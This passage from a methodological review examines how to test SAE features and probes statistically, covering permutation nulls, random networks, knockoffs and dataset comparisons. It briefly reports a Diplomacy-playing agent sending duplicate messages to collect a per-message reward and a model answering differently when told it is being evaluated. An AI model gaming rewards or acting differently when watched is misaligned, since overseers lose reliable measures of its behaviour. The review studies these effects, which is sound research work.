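In stratified shuffling, the researcher shuffles labels separately within the multiple-choice texts and within the others. The feature fires on all 500 multiple-choice texts, which always keep 400 "hard" labels and 100 "easy" ones, so every shuffle gives a gap of exactly 60 points. The real gap is also 60 points, so the p-value is 1.

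A feature that really detects difficulty would pass, such as one that fires on 90% of hard questions and 10% of easy ones, whatever their format.

| Feature | Real gap (points) | Average gap after plain shuffling | Standard errors above it | Average gap after shuffling within formats | Standard errors above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format detector | 60 | 0 | 19 | 60 | 0 |
| Difficulty detector | 80 | 0 | 25 | 29 | 23 |

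Plain shuffling barely distinguishes the two features. It tests for chance, whereas stratified shuffling tests for one named confound.

The method is established in medical machine learning, where *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) applied it to classifiers. A follow-up, *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018), treats a null distribution centred away from chance as a sign that the classifier has learned the confound. This inference is unreliable for a single feature. The difficulty detector does not respond to format, but its null is centred on 29 points because hard questions are more often multiple-choice.

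A confound such as length must be divided into bands before shuffling. If the bands are too wide, the hard questions in each band may still be longer than the easy ones, and the test will underestimate the confound. The test is uninformative when a cue and the concept coincide exactly. In Sahoo and colleagues' data, each benchmark has only one reasoning type, so shuffling within benchmarks changes nothing and the p-value is 1 for any probe.

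Confounds of this kind can account for most of a probe's coefficient. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave four language models prompts from 11 tasks, such as naming capital cities or adding numbers. They used probes based on single SAE features to predict the probability each model assigned to the correct answer. A probe's coefficient on all prompts of a task splits exactly into two parts, one from differences among prompts with the same answer and length, and one from differences between such groups. The between-group part had a median share of 63–82%, depending on the model. Because the coefficients mostly reflected differences in answer and prompt length, Guo and colleagues did the rest of their analysis within groups.

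### Dead salmons and randomised networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, which was common practice at the time.

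*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for interpreting neural networks produce similar artefacts, since many of them find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against alternatives.

Correcting for the number of tests removes only the simplest artefacts. Incompatible explanations can still fit equally well, which is a harder problem. In the paper's smallest example, a network copies its input to two units, A and B, and its output is on if either unit is on. Removing either unit alone leaves the output unchanged. An explanation that mentions only A therefore fits as well as one that mentions only B, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. Forcing each unit on and off separately shows that both matter.

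The proposed test repeats the analysis on randomised versions of the network and enters their scores in the formula above. Researchers can randomise all the weights or only some layers, or use a partly trained copy. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random. This can't test a linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives exactly the same scores, so every null draw would equal the real result. It can test claims about single neurons, because rotation changes what they respond to.

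Three experiments used 100 random networks each:

- **Sentiment of film reviews:** Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights.
- **Parts of speech:** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.
- **Locations of places:** Probes predicted latitude and longitude from place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. They explained about 45% of the variance from the token embeddings alone. After the embeddings had passed through random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained model's final layers were clearly better than that.

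These results are compatible with BERT having information about sentiment, since much of that information is already in the words and a random network preserves it. The null tests what training adds. For sentiment, BERT's advantage over random networks grew in later layers but did not become significant on 1,000 sentences. A larger sample might change that result.

If a feature beats random networks, that is evidence that it was learned in training, but it doesn't show that its label is correct. Training may well make a model better at recognising multiple-choice questions, in which case a feature for that format would beat random networks even if it were labelled "difficult questions".

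### When shuffling is too easy to beat

Shuffling is a poor null when neighbouring data points resemble each other. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) encountered this problem in *PHYSSAE*, which studies physics-informed neural networks. Each network learns to solve an equation, such as the one for heat flow, and outputs the solution at a given position and time. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 features on the activations and compared maps of where each feature fires with maps of physical quantities, such as the steepness of a shock wave. They calculated the physical maps from independent solutions, because a map calculated from the network's own output would correlate with its activations regardless of what it had learned.

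The test used 4,000 points. If these points were independent, a correlation of 0.08 would be five standard errors above zero. But the maps are smooth, so nearby points have almost the same value, and the 4,000 points contain far fewer independent values. Two unrelated smooth maps can easily have a correlation well above 0.08. Shuffling one of the maps turns it into noise, and its correlation with the other map becomes tiny. Every concept passed this shuffle test by more than five standard errors.

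Tokens from one document share a topic and a style, so a test that shuffles labels token by token can make almost any topic feature look significant. Shuffling the labels of whole documents avoids this.

Patil and colleagues built their null distribution from 20 other networks instead of from shuffling. Five of these networks were untrained, and 15 were trained on different equations. A concept passed if the tested network's score exceeded the 95th percentile of the other networks' scores. Of 25 concepts, 13 passed for the best single SAE feature and 16 for a linear probe on the whole layer. If training made no difference, only about one should pass by chance. For the steepness of a shock wave, the probe explained 85% of the variance, compared with a null threshold of 42.5%.

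The network for heat flow solved its equation with an error of 0.1%, yet none of its three concepts passed this test for single features. The solution is so smooth that any network of this kind represents it, trained or not, so comparing against this null can't show what training added. A network for fast-moving waves had an error of 98%, but all four of its concepts passed. Training had clearly changed that network without teaching it the right solution.

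The null distribution is also coarse. The 15 trained networks cover only five equations, with three networks for each, so they are less varied than 15 networks trained on different equations would be. A score can exceed the 95th percentile of 20 null values even when one of them is higher, which gives a p-value of 2/21, or almost 0.10.

A follow-up makes the main finding more convincing. Before training networks on three new equations, Patil and colleagues recorded five predictions, along with the thresholds and scoring rules. All five held, and 23 of 24 individual checks passed. One prediction was that a quantity any network represents would not beat the null. By contrast, for the diffusion term of one equation, the probe explained 99% of the variance, against 15% for the null.

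They also checked a possible confound that random networks can't rule out, which is that a network has to represent its own output. A simple formula based on position, time and that output explained 81–96% of the variance in the advection terms but only 36–70% in the diffusion terms, so the diffusion terms provide better evidence that the activations contain more than the output.

### Testing 65,536 features

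With a threshold of 5%, an SAE with 65,536 features produces about 3,277 false hits even if none of the features has anything to do with the concept. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536}\approx 7.6\times10^{-7}$$

This threshold keeps the chance of even one false hit at 5% or less. But with $B$ permutations, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so no feature could pass with 1,000 permutations, and reaching the threshold takes about 1.3 million.

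A Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers also lowers the significance threshold, from 0.05 to 0.0042. The experiments with 100 random networks can't produce a p-value below 0.0099, so no layer could have passed.

Another method needs far fewer permutations. For each shuffle, the researcher records only the highest score across all features, then compares each real score with the distribution of these maxima. A feature whose real score exceeds at least 95% of the maxima is significant at about the 5% level after correction, and 999 shuffles are enough for this test. The scores need a common scale, such as standard errors, because otherwise the features with the noisiest scores determine the maxima. Hemerik notes that permutation methods can be much more powerful when the tests depend on each other. A hundred nearly identical features reach their highest scores on the same shuffles,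 so they raise the maxima little more than one feature would, while the Bonferroni correction treats them as a hundred separate tests.

### The false discovery rate

Someone looking for promising features may accept some false hits if most of the hits are real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false hits among all hits. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level $q$:

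1. Sort the p-values of all $m$ features from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$.
3. Accept the first $k$ features.

Suppose $q$ is 10% and this procedure accepts 1,000 of 65,536 features. The 1,000th smallest p-value must then be at most $1{,}000\times0.1/65{,}536\approx0.0015$. If nearly all features were unrelated to the concept, about 100 of them would fall below that value by chance, which is 10% of the 1,000 accepted features.

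The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli works for any dependence, but it is about 11.7 times as strict for 65,536 features.

None of these corrections protects against confounds. If hard questions are more often multiple-choice, a feature that detects numbered options counts as a true discovery, because its association with difficulty is real.

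### Testing on data held back from selection

Researchers can reduce the number of tests by choosing features on one part of the data and testing only those features on another part, which must play no role in the choice. For ten chosen features, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, which takes only 199 permutations to reach. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which checks features by removing them from the model, also selects and judges them on separate texts.

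A careful version of this procedure comes from biology. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, search DNA and RNA sequences for properties that predict a label, such as whether an enzyme pauses there. Language models propose many of the candidate properties, so the risk of plausible but false findings resembles the risk with SAE labels. The procedure has six steps:

1. Set aside a test set at the start, keeping related sequences, such as those from the same gene, on the same side of the split.
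2. Fit the models and select up to ten features, then do the same with shuffled labels as a control.
3. Repeat the selection on 100 random halves of the remaining data to see how often it picks each feature.
4. Open the test set once. For each feature, compare the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 with the distances under 100,000 label permutations, and correct the p-values for multiple testing.
5. Remove each selected feature from the final model, refit the model and measure how much worse it predicts the test set.
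6. Check the procedure itself. With shuffled labels it should find nothing, and with artificial labels generated from five known features it should recover those five.

Step 6 is rare in work on SAEs, but it would help researchers interpret negative results. For example, Ma and colleagues' search for reasoning features lacked a known positive case.

A large SAE would need more permutations. With 100,000 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is about $10^{-5}$, which is above the Bonferroni threshold for 65,536 features. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% could reject the null for features with that p-value only if at least 14 features had it.

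In a study of mouse DNA, Saveliev and colleagues recovered the known result that how often the letter C comes directly before G predicts where a chemical mark first returns to the DNA. This property alone gave an AUROC of 0.84 on the test set. They acknowledge that a feature can pass all the checks and still be a proxy for something unmeasured, or reflect the structure of one dataset. Splitting a dataset at random puts the same confounds in both parts, so testing on independent data from another source is more convincing.

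### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without permutations. Each feature gets an artificial copy that behaves like it but has no additional connection to the labels, and a real feature has to outperform its copy. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative:

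1. Keep the 512 features with the highest average values, so that there are many more sentences than features.
2. Create a copy of each feature without looking at the labels. Exchanging any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged.
3. Train a single linear classifier on all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
4. For each feature $j$, subtract the size of its copy's weight from the size of its own: $W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$.
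5. Accept every feature with $W_j\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1+N^-(t)}{N^+(t)}\le q$$

Here $N^+(t)$ is the number of features with $W \ge t$, and $N^-(t)$ is the number with $W \le -t$.

A feature that adds no information beyond the other features is as likely to score below its copy as above it. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are due to chance.

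With $q=0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and Enkhbayar accepted 129 of the 512 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a value of −0.158 or lower. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious.

The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. The test measures whether a feature helps a classifier that already has the other features, so two features that both track praise could each fail because the other makes it redundant. The 10% rate is an average over many repetitions of the experiment, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false, contrary to what Enkhbayar suggests.

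Enkhbayar also cites the difference in $W$ between accepted and rejected features, a Cohen's $d$ of 1.79, as evidence of real signal. But accepted features have higher $W$ by definition, and splitting Gaussian noise at its top quarter gives a $d$ of about 2.7 calculated the same way.

### Do SAE features follow a bell curve?

The guarantee depends on making copies with the right distribution, and Enkhbayar assumed that the features jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). In the simplest case, a feature $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1 that is unrelated to the others, the copy is

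$$\tilde x=(1-s)\,x+\sqrt{1-(1-s)^2}\;u$$

where $u$ is bell-curve noise and $s$ sets how different the copy is from the original. The copy has the same mean and variance as the feature. If $x$ follows a bell curve, so does the copy, and exchanging the two makes no detectable difference.

SAE features are never negative, and most are zero on most texts, so they don't follow a bell curve. One of Enkhbayar's top features fires on only 5.2% of the sentences, and even the most frequently active of the top ten is zero on about a quarter of them. A bell curve with the same mean and variance as the 5.2% feature would be negative on at least 40% of the sentences and almost never exactly zero. The zeros therefore distinguish the real feature from its copy, so exchanging the two changes the distribution. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) adds that a feature's values often form several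 peaks.

How much this matters is uncertain. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proved that the false discovery rate rises in proportion to the error in the assumed distribution, so small errors do little harm. In simulations, *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) found the method highly robust to a wrong model. But its simulated features came from smooth, heavy-tailed distributions, which are much closer to a bell curve than the distribution of a feature that is zero 95% of the time.

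A simulation by Guo and colleagues gives some reason for caution, although it concerns a different statistical method. Their 95% confidence intervals for one quantity contained the true value 96–97% of the time when activations followed a bell curve, but only 82–84% of the time when they came from sparse features like those of an SAE.

The violated assumption removes the guarantee that was the reason for using knockoffs, though it doesn't show that the 129 features are false. A researcher could still check the method on the real feature values by generating artificial labels from 50 known features, running the procedure and measuring what share of the accepted features are not among the 50. If that share stayed near 10% over many repetitions, the bell-curve copies would be good enough in practice. Enkhbayar doesn't report such a check.

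Even perfect copies wouldn't remove confounds. If positive reviews were longer than negative ones, a feature for length would score higher than its copy unless the other features already accounted for length.

### Which null to use

The table shows which of the four claims each null distribution tests, or gives a narrower question if it tests none of them. It includes nulls from earlier sections.

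| Null | What it tests | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across all texts | Association: is the score better than luck? | Any confound |
| Labels shuffled within each format | Part of generality: is there an association beyond format? | Confounds other than format; it has no power if format and concept coincide exactly |
| Random tag for each word (control task) | How much can the probe memorise about individual words? | Cues such as spelling that also work for new words |
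| Contrasting prompt pairs with randomly reversed signs | Association: does a direction built from the pairs do better than an arbitrary one? | A cue that separates both the pairs and the test prompts |
| Knockoff copies | Association: does the feature add anything to the other features? | Confounds; it gives no guarantee if the copies have the wrong distribution |
| Networks with random weights | Origin: did training matter? | A cue that the model learned to recognise in training |
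| Networks trained on other tasks | Origin: did training on this task matter? | Whether the network learned the task correctly |
| SAEs with random parts | Did the SAE need training to reach its score? | Whether the language model learned the concept |
| Equally large changes in random directions | Use: does this direction affect behaviour more than others? | Whether the label describes the effect |

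## How far can features be trusted to describe a dataset?

SAE features are fairly reliable for finding differences between sets of texts, but much less reliable for explaining them. When researchers built known differences into test data, features recovered most of them. In real data, several of the strongest findings came from the source, format or length of the texts. Such findings can be true of the dataset but mislead readers who assume they are about what the texts mean.

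### Comparing datasets feature by feature

The toolkit that Jiang and colleagues built compares datasets in six steps:

1. Run every text through the reader model and record each feature's highest value on any token.
2. Reduce this value to a yes or no, according to whether the feature fired.
3. Calculate the share of texts in each dataset on which the feature fires, and subtract one share from the other. With several datasets, subtract the highest share among the others from the share in the target dataset.
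4. Keep up to 200 features with the largest differences, ignoring any below 3 percentage points, and write new labels for them based on these texts.
5. Have a language model condense the labels into at most ten hypotheses.
6. Have a judge model read each text and decide whether it has the property in each hypothesis. A hypothesis counts as valid if the shares differ by more than 1 point.

The final figures therefore come from the judge's reading of the texts, which partly protects them against wrong labels. For example, the judge found that Grok-4 offered further help or interaction 46 points more often than the next model, GPT-5.

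Jiang and colleagues tested the first three steps on film descriptions sorted by genre and chatbot answers in different tones, where the differences were already known. GPT-5 compared the labels of the top five features with the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related label and 0 for an unrelated one. The features averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. When GPT-5 instead read both datasets and described the main difference, it scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones, so features have no clear advantage in accuracy on such easy cases.

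The main advantage of features is that they require fewer tokens. Jiang and colleagues compared the toolkit with two methods in which a language model reads answers to the same prompt side by side, then summarises or clusters the differences. Comparing three models with their rivals took 3.5 million tokens with features and 25–28 million without them, because each answer's feature values can be reused in every comparison. With only two sets of answers, features saved about half the tokens. These token ratios aren't price ratios, because the tokens went through different models.

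Features also produced valid hypotheses more often than the other two methods when many models were compared, and about as often when there were only two. The methods agreed on some of the largest differences. For example, clustering also found Grok-4's offers of further interaction, with a gap of 46 points, and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B uses tables heavily.

### Finding properties that occur together

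The toolkit also looks for pairs of features that fire on the same texts more often than chance would predict. It scores them by normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of texts on which feature $i$ fires, and $P(i,j)$ is the share on which both features fire. The score is 1 if the features only fire together, 0 if they fire independently, and −1 if they never fire together. If one feature fires on 2% of texts, another on 4%, and both on 1%, they fire together 12.5 times as often as they would by chance, and the score is 0.55.

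Most high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so Jiang and colleagues keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings. Rare features need to be excluded too, because two features that each fire on only one text score 1 if they happen to fire on the same one. With 61,521 labelled features there are about 1.9 billion pairs, so such coincidences would be common.

To test the method, they planted small groups of artificial texts in samples of the Pile. One group was in Croatian with many emojis, another explained baseball rules in slang, and a third gave conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. Features recovered all of these combinations, even in a corpus of 10,000 texts. A language model given the same corpus in ten batches of 1,000 was much less consistent. The table shows the number of batches in which it detected each combination, at each share of planted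 texts.

| Planted combination | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative opinion | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The test is somewhat lenient. Jiang and colleagues counted a pair as a success if its labels contained certain keywords, and they accepted "Russian" as a match for Croatian. They also knew what they had planted, while a researcher with real data would have to pick it out of a list of candidates. The results also depend on the SAE. An SAE with about 16,000 features for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B recovered nothing, probably because it often had no relevant features. For example, none of its labels mentioned Croatian or Slavic.

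### When the source explains the correlation

In the Pile, the toolkit found that features for questions and answers occur together with features for software. Jiang and colleagues read the texts and found discussions in the style of StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites that is one of the Pile's main sources. The pattern is therefore not good evidence that programmers ask more questions than other people. Similarly, features for biography occurred together with features for categories because Wikipedia articles end with lists of categories.

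A single source can create such a link. Suppose 10% of a corpus comes from a programming forum, where every text is a question with answers about software. In the rest of the corpus, 1% of texts are in question-and-answer form and 2% are about software, and these properties are unrelated. Across the whole corpus, 10.9% of texts are in question-and-answer form, 11.8% are about software, and about 10% are both, which gives an NPMI of 0.89. Yet the NPMI is 0 outside the forum, and neither property varies within it, so no correlation can be measured there.

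A judge model would confirm this correlation because the two properties do occur together. But the correlation comes from how the sources are structured, so it is a mistake to interpret it as a relation between the properties themselves. Calculating the score separately for each source would reveal this error, for the same reason that shuffling labels within each format reveals a format confound.

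The choice of comparison can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,000 coding problems, either without a system prompt or with one saying that it was being evaluated. The evaluation prompt made detailed step-by-step answers 22 points more common. But a prompt saying that the model was deployed in production raised a similarly worded property by 18 points, so most of the effect may come from having any such prompt. Comparing the two prompts directly would isolate the part due to evaluation.

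Sometimes an artefact in the data is what a researcher needs to find. Tulu-3 is an open model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on examples of prompts and good responses. Jiang and colleagues examined 10,000 of those examples and found that features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt co-occurred with features for "hope" in the response. The responses contained the stock phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the examples. A language model searching the same data missed the link.

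They then tested whether Tulu-3 had learned this habit, using new prompts that varied the subject, the number of parts and the presence of a character. Tulu-3 used the phrase on problems that had several parts and a character, even on some coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but different training, never used it. Varying the cues separately showed which ones mattered, which the correlation alone could not show.

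### Longer texts trigger more features

A feature that occasionally fires by mistake has more opportunities to do so in a long text. If it misfires on one token in 1,000, independently each time, the chance that it fires at least once in $n$ tokens is

$$1-0.999^n$$

If a feature fires at random on 0.1% of tokens, the chance that it fires at least once is 18% in a text of 200 tokens and 55% in one of 800. A concise model and a wordy one whose texts had these lengths would therefore differ by 37 points on this feature, even though it is unrelated to either model.

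The main description in Jiang and colleagues' paper counts a feature as firing if it has more than one active token, but the appendix requires at least one. The stricter rule helps but doesn't solve the problem.

| Rule | 200-token texts (%) | 800-token texts (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one active token | 18 | 55 | 37 |
| More than one active token | 1.7 | 19 | 17 |

Both gaps are far above the 3-point cutoff for keeping a feature. The stricter rule even raises the ratio between long and short texts, from about 3 to about 11. Real misfires probably cluster in certain texts rather than occur independently, which would change these figures.

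Jiang and colleagues compare models on the same prompts, so the topics match, but they don't report matching the lengths of the answers, only limiting each text to 2,048 tokens. The judge model removes many simple misfires by checking whether the property is present. But longer answers also contain more real disclaimers, examples and lists, so a judge could correctly find more disclaimers in one model's answers only because that model writes more.

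No correction for answer length is perfect. Dividing by length would make a single closing offer of help count for a quarter as much in an 800-token answer as in a 200-token one. Cutting all answers to their first 200 tokens would remove the offer from the longer answer. Comparing only answers of similar length avoids both problems but leaves out answers that have no match.

Text length matters less for correlations. Suppose half the texts have 200 tokens and half have 800, and two unrelated features each misfire on one token in 1,000. Both are more likely to fire on the long texts, so they fire on the same text more often than chance predicts, but their NPMI is only 0.13. Jiang and colleagues looked for scores above 0.6 or 0.8, which such misfires wouldn't reach.

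### Features that change during training

Comparisons over time add another problem, because many things change together. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters as it learned to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, alliances and betrayal. The main dataset contains 900 game transcripts, 36 from each of 25 training steps in one successful run. The researchers ran the transcripts through Gemma 3 and an SAE with about 262,000 features, counting only text the agent wrote.

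Researchers summarised each feature's activity in a transcript in four ways: whether it fired, its highest value, its average and its sum. They then correlated each summary with the training step, once using rank correlation and once by fitting a curve that could only rise or only fall. This gave every feature eight scores, and so eight chances to look interesting. A language model rated the highest-scoring features, discarded dull ones and grouped those with similar labels, such as features for speaking like Napoleon.

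Anything that drifts during training correlates with the training step, whether or not it matters to the game. The reward included 0.02 points for each message sent in certain phases, and late in training the agent increasingly sent duplicates. More messages can mean longer transcripts, which raise the summed activation of almost any feature. Whether a feature fired at all is barely informative in such long texts, because a feature that misfires on one token in 1,000 has a 99% chance of firing somewhere in 5,000 tokens.

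The 900 transcripts also provide less evidence than 900 independent ones would. The 36 transcripts from each step come from the same version of the model, so a quirk of that version affects all of them. A correlation of about 0.07 would be significant at the 5% level with 900 independent transcripts, but it would have to be about 0.4 with 25 independent steps. Even the steps aren't independent, because each version of the model is made by slightly changing the one before. A habit that grew or faded at random could end up far from where it started and correlate strongly with time. Only further training runs could show whether this training usually produces the Napoleon persona or did so by chance in this run.

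### Do the Diplomacy findings help anyone?

The researchers tested whether their hypotheses helped a judge model tell early training from late. The judge saw two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and had to put them in order, once with the hypothesis and once without. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved the judge's accuracy. The hypotheses tested included some that a language model had written after reading summaries of the transcripts.

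| Source of hypotheses | Passed | Rated helpful by experts | Rated interpretable by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Model-written summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The pass rates are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose one excerpt in each pair from texts on which the feature fired. If the hypothesis was that imperial language increases, the late excerpt contained imperial language and the early one was random. A judge told about the hypothesis would then pick the right excerpt even if such language had been equally common throughout training, so the test mainly shows that the judge can recognise what the hypothesis describes. The researchers also had a fairer test of change, which used two random excerpts, but these pass rates don't come from it.

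The counts for the other two sources are also puzzling, because all six examples the study lists, three single features and three summaries, have p-values above 0.05. Short excerpts also put the summaries at a disadvantage, since an alliance against Germany may take many turns to become visible, while a reader can spot the word "Wait" immediately.

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment provided the ratings in the table, judging 54 hypotheses without knowing their source. They preferred the summaries, which did worst with the judge model. Their ratings measure whether a hypothesis seems worth exploring, not whether it is true.

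In a second study, 32 volunteers tried to put excerpts in order, with and without a hypothesis. Accuracy improved with 7 of the 12 hypotheses based on groups of features and 1 of the 6 based on summaries. If the hypotheses had no effect and each result were equally likely to go up or down, at least 7 of 12 would improve 39% of the time. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 52, but each hypothesis had only about 15 responses, out of 277 in total.

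Finally, the researchers added ten of the behaviours to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model playing as France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, a gain of 14.2%. They report ten games in each condition and a t-statistic of 2.91 ($p=0.006$). With ten games each, however, the published averages and standard deviations give

$$t=\frac{43.65-38.20}{\sqrt{(8.06^2+2.24^2)/10}}\approx2.06$$

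This result is just short of significance at the 5% level. The published value would be consistent with 20 games in each condition. The baseline also received no extra advice, while the additions included sensible strategies such as building coalitions. Ten tips from a Diplomacy handbook might have worked equally well, so the gain is weak evidence that the features identified what the trained model had learned.

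The best-supported finding is one that the researchers checked without using features. Two features suggested that the agent was repeating both its messages and its diary entries, although only messages earned a reward. A simple text search for repetitions showed the same two trends. The search confirms the behaviour in this run, whatever the features represent, but it is still a hypothesis that the habit spread from the rewarded messages to the unrewarded diary entries.

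### Was a text in the training data?

Researchers also compare sets of texts to detect benchmark contamination, where a model's training data included test questions that the model may remember. They can train a probe to separate suspect questions from questions the model has probably never seen, but the probe will use any difference between the two sets. If the unseen questions are newer, for example, it can rely on their topics.

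*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites Das and colleagues, who separated several such datasets well with a text-only baseline. A good probe score on those datasets is therefore not evidence of memorization. An earlier contamination probe by Liu and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.698 on a dataset split by date. It scored only 0.540 and 0.519 on a model deliberately trained on some of the test questions, where the trained-on and unseen questions came from the same source.

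Braun's stricter procedure requires the two sets to be so similar that nobody could tell them apart from the text alone. The probe reads activations from the question only, because activations from the answer may reveal how well the model is doing instead of whether it remembers the question. Braun then measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer and subtracts the pattern that surface differences would produce. Shuffling the labels and retraining the probe gives a null distribution.

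Simulations showed why the correction is necessary. When surface differences became easier to detect in later layers, a test that assumed they were equally detectable in every layer reported contamination in 72% of uncontaminated cases. The surface pattern also varied between layers in real Pythia models, by up to 29.1 percentage points for sets split by date.

But the correction is itself an estimate. When Braun repeated it with different random splits of the data, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up, and the total standard deviation is

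$$\sqrt{1+1.30^2}\approx1.64\quad\text{to}\quad\sqrt{1+1.56^2}\approx1.85$$

times as large as the null distribution alone suggests. A result 2.4 standard deviations above the null is then only 1.3 to 1.5 above it. The study's one significant result changed from $p=0.0075$ to $p=0.0745$.

Braun found no contamination in four well-matched comparisons from the Pile. The procedure also found none in the models deliberately trained on test questions, so it missed known contamination. It avoids many false alarms, but a negative result doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated. We still don't know whether models have a detectable direction for familiar text.

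### Detecting AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text have a similar problem with sources, because the human and AI texts in a collection often differ in more than authorship. Jiang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a feature that separated human from AI texts fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. Such a feature may separate them only in that dataset.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* tests its detectors on new collections and removes features with unreliable labels. For each feature, a language model writes a label from ten documents, then uses the label to predict how strongly the feature fires on 50 others. The researchers keep the feature only if the predicted and true rankings correlate at 0.7 or more. A linear classifier then combines the highest value of each remaining feature.

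The detectors were trained on 610,000 texts from people and 41 language models. The table gives their AUROCs on other texts from the same collection and on three new test sets.

| Detector | Same collection | New set 1 | New set 2 | New set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, punctuation and other style measures | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Gemma 2 2B, retrained as a detector | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
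| SAE features of the retrained model | 0.992 | 0.911 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| SAE features of the original model | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

The retrained model is almost perfect on familiar texts but loses 14 points on the second new set. It probably learned cues that are specific to its training collection, and the SAE features taken from it inherit the problem. Features of the original model lose less than 3 points on any set, which is good evidence that they generalise. (For this detector, the researchers adjusted the SAE to the training texts but left the language model unchanged.)

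These scores don't show whether the improvement comes from using features or from leaving the language model unchanged. A linear probe on the original model's activations would help separate the two explanations. The detector also uses each feature's maximum activation over the whole text, so a difference in length between human and AI texts could still raise its scores if the new collections have the same difference.

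The last detector in the table scores between 0.953 and 0.978 without the requirement that labels be reliable. Adding that requirement lowers the score only slightly, so readable features contain most of the useful information. But a label that passes the reliability test can still name the wrong property, which matters to a student accused of cheating.

### Features as a source of hypotheses

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when researchers don't yet know which concept they are looking for, and that other tools are usually better when they do. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers based on SAE features did no better than classifiers based on the activations themselves. This is expected, since the features are calculated from the activations. In another comparison, four simpler methods were better than SAEs at detecting concepts across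 a set of 500.

When researchers don't know which concepts matter, an SAE gives them thousands of candidates to rank by how well each predicts an outcome. In 2025, Movva and colleagues applied this method to reader responses to news headlines. They found that headlines mentioning surprise or shock attracted more engagement. Surprise is a familiar concept, but they didn't have to suspect in advance that it mattered.

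The division between known and unknown concepts isn't strict. Jiang and colleagues also used features to search for texts with a given property, and compared the results with a search based on OpenAI's text embeddings and example phrases written by a language model. Across six datasets, features did better on three, about equally well on two and worse on one. They were good at finding answers stuck in a repetitive loop, with an average precision of 0.532, where 1 means that every matching text comes first. The embedding search scored 0.129 because it tended to return texts about repetition.

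For sexually explicit text in the Pile, however, the score fell from 0.436 to 0.063, even though the best-matching feature was labelled "Sexually explicit erotic narrative passages". A feature with a suitable label may therefore not find most of the relevant texts.

Errors like this do less damage when researchers use features only to generate hypotheses. A poorly labeled feature can still lead a researcher to a real pattern, if they then test the pattern on the texts themselves. The test needs fresh data, including texts in which the suspected confound varies independently of the pattern.

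Language models can also propose hypotheses directly. In the Diplomacy study, their summaries captured strategies that developed over a whole game, while features captured local habits such as royal titles and self-correction. Using both methods gives a wider range of hypotheses.

A search based on features is also limited to what the SAE contains. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features in the toolkit's SAE have no published label, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, removed many features related to harmful content. If two models differed mainly in how they write about weapons, the toolkit might miss the difference, and its list of hypotheses wouldn't show that anything was missing.

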